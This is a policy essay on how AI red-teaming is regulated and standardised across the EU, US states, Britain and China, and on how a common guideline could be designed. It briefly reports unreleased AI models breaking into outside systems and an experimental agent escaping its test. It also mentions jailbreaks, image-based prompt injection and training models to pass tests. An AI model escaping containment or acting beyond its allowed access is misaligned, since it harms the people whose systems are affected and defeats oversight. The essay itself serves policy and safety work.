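The Commission also needs access to models before it can test them. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. By September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. MLex called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

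### Whether the law covers tests before release

It is unclear whether the Act applied to OpenAI's models when they broke into systems at Hugging Face, because the models were unreleased and undergoing an internal test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial to gather data, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

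On the broadest reading, the exemption lasts until the public can use the model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that it ends earlier, when the company starts using the model internally. Training and experiments before that point would still be exempt. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act could not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes and starts operating in the real world.

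Some of the European Commission's guidance supports the view that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own product normally places the model on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might amount to placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

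Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs updating if the broad reading is correct, because the risk begins when the technology exists rather than when the public gets access to it.

The answer affects whether a developer has to red-team a model that it uses only internally, or one that it shelves before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It also affects incident reporting. Signatories to the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but after an agent escaped, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

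Some exemption for contained experiments makes sense, because a developer cannot assess a model's risks without first testing it. The case for an exemption is much weaker when the test environment has an open internet connection, as in AISI's hacking test that July.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers choose their tests but requires them to disclose what they did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policies. Regulating too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

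SB 53, as passed in 2025, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply without red-teaming by describing what it did instead.

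California would not forbid the launch in the example. The company would have to do whatever its own framework prescribed for such a jailbreak, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million if it didn't. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to require.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. Under the version agreed in December 2025, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

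SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code all also require developers to plan for and report on the risks of using their own models internally, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. In California, developers send summaries of these internal assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a report published only at release would have come too late to reduce the risks of that period.

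### Voluntary tests and bills in Washington

President Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share red-team results with the government. Since President Trump revoked it, the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary tests. An order of 2 June 2026 required officials to create a framework for testing how well leading models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that officials finished the framework on time and that talks on the next steps were under way in August. The tests take place before a model's wider release, but developers may decline them. The tests measure only hacking, so they would not cover the biological jailbreak.

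A developer that takes part in testing may face legal consequences if the result is bad. Ten days after the June order, the government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 because of the jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. The model had already been released, and no law required testing.

Congress could make some of these arrangements more formal. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists ten bills the committee has passed, including the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) and the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333). The committee reports that it passed H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. Such votes only send a bill to the full House. A bill becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

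### Britain's debate over compulsory access

In Britain, developers decide whether AISI may test their models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. The public cannot always find out which models the institute has tested. In January, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models, and the government replied in writing that it did not give "a running commentary".

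The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in November that voluntary cooperation was not enough. AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot require developers to let it see a model before release or to tell it about incidents. If it considers a model unsafe and the developer disagrees, it cannot make the developer act.

The committee recommended action on ten gaps in the country's framework. The most relevant to red-teaming are the lack of a legal power to access models, of evidence before release that a model is safe, and of independent checks on companies' claims. The committee also wants the government to be able to restrict or halt a model's use, and suggests that developers may need a legal duty to prevent harm. It thinks ministers accountable to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable. If the government adopted all this, AISI could demand the evidence about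 the biological jailbreak, and ministers could stop the launch.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps while embedded in their companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He offered this as one of four principles for an international discussion, and it has no legal force. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence published by one evaluator.

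A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Most leading developers are American or Chinese and could launch late in Britain or not at all. This is a serious objection to a British power to block releases, but a weaker one to a right of access for AISI, because several of these companies already let the institute test their models early. The committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. If many countries had the same rules, developers would have less reason to avoid Britain.

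## What a common guideline should fix

Two companies that say they have red-teamed a model may have done very different things. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON, and read 104 research papers. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers in others spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some teams looked for risks to national security, and others looked for anything "harmful". Examples of what went wrong were published for only half of the exercises, and nobody published the full cost of any of them.

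The papers varied just as much. People did the testing by hand in 20 of them, AI models helped write or check the tests in 42, 14 used automated search, and 28 attacked one part of a model, such as its training. Two thirds of the papers studied only harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 studied only harms that almost nobody would accept, such as leaking private data.

Feffer and colleagues call it "security theater" to offer red-teaming as the answer to every risk. They accept that companies may do good work in private. In all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But none of the six exercises led a company to hold back its model, and outsiders often could not tell whether anyone had dealt with the problems. A company can then use an exercise as a stamp of approval.

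Heidari, one of the survey's authors, turned these gaps into a list of questions for the workshop that Carnegie Mellon University held in February 2024. The documents of 2025 and 2026 have answered some of them:

| Phase | Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which version is the target, and which safeguards are on? | Mostly answered. The Japanese guide requires a description of the system and its defences. |
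| Before | What is the threat model? | Partly. Most documents ask for one but let the team choose it. |
| Before | What counts as success? | Partly. FAR.AI sets a figure, but most guides leave this to the team. |
| Before | Who is on the team? | Partly. The EU's Code requires outside testers, but the company chooses them. |
| During | How much time and computing power do testers have? | Partly. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report computing power and effort. |
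| During | What instructions do they get? | Mostly open |
| During | What access do they have? | Partly. The EU's Code grants independent evaluators wide access after release. |
| After | Who sees the report, and who can verify it? | Partly. The EU's AI Office gets test results and samples, and the public sees much less. |
| After | Did the exercise work, and what happens to the flaws? | Mostly answered. The Japanese guide ends with a check of the repairs. |

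The steps of a red-teaming exercise are no longer very controversial. The remaining disputes are about what the results are for, who may produce them and who gets to see them.

### Finding failures or measuring them

Bullwinkel and colleagues make a good case for leaving numbers out. When a model has new abilities, their team first has to work out what harm could result, so there is nothing to measure yet. In one operation, a model usually refused illegal requests in writing but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. The developers could act on that without knowing exactly how often it happened. A team under pressure to report a high success rate may also keep repeating the attack that works best. Even Chouldechova and colleagues, who explain how to measure properly, say that not all red-teaming can or should produce measurements.

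Someone also has to decide which flaws to fix first and whether a repair has worked. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that red-teaming should become a "governed measurement discipline", in which a company can trace each result from the test to the repair and on to its policies. If the online shop had recorded only that the doctored photo "works", it could not tell whether a repair had cut the success rate from 15 per cent to 5 or changed nothing.

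Anyone who uses red-teaming to measure has to control the instructions given to testers, as well as the prompts and the judge. Heidari warned the workshop that these instructions could influence what testers find, and she later helped to test this. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways they differed, including how long the instructions were, what examples they gave and whether they defined harm.

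The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK's AISI and the Korean university KAIST. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each version, and a program refined them and sent them to five open-weight models. The attacker, the method of refinement and the judge stayed the same. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results:

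| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Specific instructions sometimes triggered refusals that broad ones did not. Against the model GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, and 5.3 per cent when they emphasised making the poison ricin. Across the experiment, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, slightly less than the 1.31 for a change of target model.

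The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm. Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove examples and definitions themselves, so other features of the five original texts may explain part of the difference. They also used a program as the attacker, and people may respond to instructions differently. Still, readers can't tell much from the difference between two success rates without seeing the instructions the attackers were given.

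A guideline could settle much of this dispute by requiring each team to declare in advance whether it is looking for failures or estimating a rate. A team that publishes a rate for comparison would have to meet the conditions Chouldechova and colleagues set and disclose its instructions. The judge needs a precise definition of harm, but if the lower success rate in the experiment reflects a real effect, it may be better not to give that definition to the attackers.

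Nobody yet knows how stable such rates would be under a common guideline. To find out, several qualified teams could attack the same system independently. If one reported 4 per cent and another 20 per cent despite following the same rules, the rate would depend more on the team than on the system, and the guideline should require only findings, not a rate.

### The model or the whole system

One model may run inside thousands of products, so a flaw that testers find in the model needs to be fixed only once. Testing models also makes them easier to compare, and a model with published weights may have no finished system to test. The online shop would benefit from model testing because it has neither the skill nor the access to find out whether its rented model helps people make nerve agents.

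Bullwinkel and colleagues found that products built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks, depending on their filters, databases and other parts. Testing the model therefore cannot replace testing the product.

Most experts at the workshop wanted both models and systems to be tested, as OpenAI and Mozilla also recommended to NIST. Deciding who has to do which tests is harder. The workshop's participants asked for clear responsibilities from a model's development through to later changes by its customers. It would be sensible for the model's maker to test for harms that any customer could cause, such as help with weapons, and for the shop to test whatever it added, such as refunds and access to addresses. The maker would need to tell the shop about known weaknesses, because the shop cannot plan for a photo attack it doesn't know about.

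Incident records could show whether this division puts the effort in the right place. Investigators could trace each incident to the model, to another component or to the connection between them. Developers could also retest a sample of their model findings on finished products and count how many recur. If few do, regulators should pay more attention to systems.

### A process, a list of tests or a pass mark

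A prescribed process suits almost any system and does not go out of date when someone invents a new attack. The draft ISO/IEC specification takes this approach, offering guidance for every kind of AI technology. But a company can follow every step with a weak team and no interest in the result. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming becomes a "performative exercise" unless the company tracks each problem, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused a new one. A process can include these duties, but it cannot guarantee that the team will find the important problems.

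Prescribing test content guarantees that every team covers a minimum. Every team would have to try prompt injection through images, for example, even if its members had never thought of it. But prescribed tests can also waste time when they don't suit the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that large models can often read instructions in a coded form such as base64, which smaller models may not understand. Testing a small model with coded attacks would then show nothing. They offer their own way of describing findings as a set of parts that others can adapt, because they think a single framework is often too restrictive.

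A pass mark forces a decision. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services in effect since 1 November 2025, lists 31 types of risk and requires at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's output to be free of all of them. The mark applies to what the model produces before any further processing, so filtering the output cannot help a model pass. A service cannot comply by refusing everything either, because it has to answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy content.

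An overall mark can hide a serious weakness. If the sample covers the 31 risks equally, a model that fails every question about three of them and passes all the others scores 90.3 per cent, which is enough to pass. And if a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, someone who asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one. That may be tolerable for insults but not for weapons, so a pass mark needs separate limits for the most serious harms, with a stated number of attempts. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also think it unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

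A common process is currently easier to justify than a general pass mark, because nobody has shown how much harm to expect from a service with a given score. Regulators could investigate this by comparing services' scores with their later incidents. If services that scored 99 per cent had no fewer serious incidents than those that scored 91, the score would not be measuring the risk of such incidents.

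### Training to the test

The main objection to prescribed tests is that developers will train their models to pass them. This could easily happen under China's standard. The Standardization Administration of China says companies may build a bank of test questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is good practice if the second test uses new questions, but if it reuses the old ones, a higher score may show only that the model has learned them.

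A developer who knows about the photo trick should train the model to resist it. But success against known attacks can be misleading as evidence about unknown ones, as the October 2025 study of defences showed.

Critics also fear that testers will stop exploring once they have a list to complete. The experiment on instructions gives this some support: as the instructions described a threat to people's autonomy more narrowly, the success rate against one small model fell from 23.8 to 9.7 per cent. But testers with complete freedom may not explore either, since those short of time tend to repeat whatever is easiest.

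Buyers need some fixed tests to compare models, and developers need them to tell whether an update has made a model worse. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends regular red-teaming to check whether updates have introduced new weaknesses or undone earlier fixes.

One solution is to split each exercise into a fixed core and free exploration. The core would specify the harms, the number of attempts, the judge and the instructions. During free exploration, testers would have the same target but no list of harms, and the team would report distinct confirmed findings instead of a success rate. The next version of the core would include the important findings.

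The organisation in charge of the core could publish half of it and keep the other half secret. Suppose each half has 300 similar items, and a model fails 2 per cent of the published ones but 12 per cent of the secret ones. The difference is far too large to be chance, and most likely the developer trained on the published half. The secret half gives the fairer result, but outsiders cannot inspect it for bad questions. It also does not stay secret for long if the model runs on the developer's own computers, which log every test prompt, so the organisation would have to keep writing new items.

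A further weakness is that companies will spend most of their effort on the core, where others can compare their results. The guideline would therefore have to reserve some time for exploration, and nobody knows how much is enough. Researchers could randomly assign similar teams to the core alone, exploration alone or a mixture, and give every team a copy of the same system with the same planted flaws. The mixture would be worth its extra complexity only if those teams found more of the serious flaws for the same money.

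### What to publish and who checks the rest

Feffer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every public report should state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and which other evaluations the system went through. They also want teams to name any important risks they knowingly left untested. Publishing this information, or what the exercise cost, would not help an attacker much, and other organisations need the cost figures to plan their own exercises.

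Publishing the instructions word for word may be riskier because they can include working examples. The 2026 study suggests describing them instead, using its 13 dimensions. A team could say that its instructions were about 200 words long, named one area of risk, gave two examples and did not define harm.

Full prompts and outputs are the hardest case, because publishing them can force the developer to fix the flaw but also gives attackers something to copy. In 2023, researchers told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. According to the 2024 survey, OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after telling the company. In their own work on instructions, however, Feffer and colleagues cut the details from an answer about ricin and kept the full set of attacks private, offering it on request to researchers and to the affected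 developers' safety staff.

Keeping material private raises the workshop's question of who can verify the report. The central body that Lee proposes would also compare reports on different models and judge how far each model helps people beyond what they could find on the internet. Organisations would have to report to it, and members of the public could do so voluntarily. Experts at the workshop suggested something like a Computer Emergency Response Team, a type of organisation that collects and coordinates reports of security flaws. For the biological jailbreak in the earlier example, the information could go to three groups:

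| Reader | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Type of harm, version tested, description of the instructions, time and money spent, untested risks, and the result of the repair |
| A government body or approved checker | The prompts and full answers, a sample of failed attempts, and access to repeat the test |
| Other developers with the same flaw | The working attack, before any public description of it |

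The failed attempts matter because without them a company could report one impressive fix and hide how carelessly it had searched for flaws. The arrangement has two drawbacks. A central collection of working attacks would tempt thieves, and a checker that depends on companies' goodwill may be slow to criticise them.

How much to withhold should depend on how often people copy published attacks. Developers could measure this by searching their records for an attack before and after its publication. If copies appear within hours and keep succeeding, the case for delaying publication is strong. If hardly anyone uses the attack, or attackers had already been sharing it, secrecy mostly protects the developer's reputation.

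### Who may test

A developer's own team may never recommend cancelling a release, because its employer wants to launch. External testers may be more willing to recommend it but can't enforce it. Feffer and colleagues therefore suggested in 2024 using both internal and external testers, and disclosing their recommendations and the company's response. Kennedy and colleagues add that in-house testing favours the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name. Embedded assessments solve the problem of access, but they don't settle who chooses and pays the assessors.

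*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes criteria for selecting and approving elite red teams in advance. The requirements would rise with the attacker's capability, from persistent non-state groups to the best-funded governments. Teams would need skills in both ordinary security and AI, and payment and reputation should reward thorough searching over minimal compliance. This makes sense for a laboratory that has to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model, because few amateurs could imitate such an attacker.

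For many other harms, a list of approved firms would shut out useful people. The adults who joined the NIST exercise needed no qualifications to notice bad advice about food, and someone who has had an eating disorder may recognise a dangerous reply that a security expert would miss. *Organization Matters* describes the limited collaboration between subject experts, red-teamers, users and automated tools as an unresolved problem. A guideline would do better to specify what a team has to know for a given threat model, and let the team combine experts and members of the public. Among their six cases, Feffer and colleagues found no crowd that had both open instructions and plenty of time, although such testers would have less reason to settle for the easiest harm.

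Approval should also depend on results. A standards body could give teams a system with planted flaws and record how many flaws they find, how serious those flaws are and how many false alarms they raise. If approved firms do no better than others, the approved list only protects them from competition. The same test could compare a fixed fee with a bonus for each serious finding. A bonus gives testers a reason to keep looking but also to exaggerate, so someone else would have to grade the findings.

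### Languages, cultures and small firms

Testing in every language would be very expensive and may not always be necessary. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The later stages of training, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests, had used only English, but the refusals and the resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team does not know whether the same holds for languages with much less written text. A guideline could have testers start with a small sample of prompts in each language that customers use, and require a full exercise wherever the failure rate is clearly higher than in English.

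Cultural differences remain after a test is translated. A harmless joke in one country may be a serious insult in another, and Kennedy and colleagues argue that the usual lists of risks are too general to show local testers what to look for. Feffer and colleagues asked in 2024 whose values a test represents, noting that one benchmark measures agreement with Chinese values while others reflect those of the English-speaking world. Countries could more easily agree on an international core if it covered harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaking private data or writing malicious software. Local testers could define and test the rest, but hate speech, which does real damage, would then have no common measure. People in several countries could independently judge the same outputs, and the core could include the types of harm on which they mostly agree.

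The cost of red-teaming weighs most heavily on small firms. Ofcom's fictional exercise cost about £57,000, which might be more than the online shop expects to lose to fraudulent refunds. Kennedy and colleagues observe that companies building on someone else's model may be unable or unwilling to test it thoroughly, and may trust that it is safe. Public red-teaming exercises are one remedy.

Small firms should not be fully exempt, because a small company's agent can leak an address as easily as a large one's. The requirements should depend on the possible harm and on what the firm itself has added. The shop could rely on the model maker's tests for weapons, use a free set of standard attacks, and spend its own money on testing how its agent handles refunds and addresses. It is hard to judge whether this is affordable while so few companies publish what they spend. Figures for the cost of each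 serious finding, by type of team and harm, would show which tests a small firm can reasonably do itself and which a public body or the model's maker should pay for.
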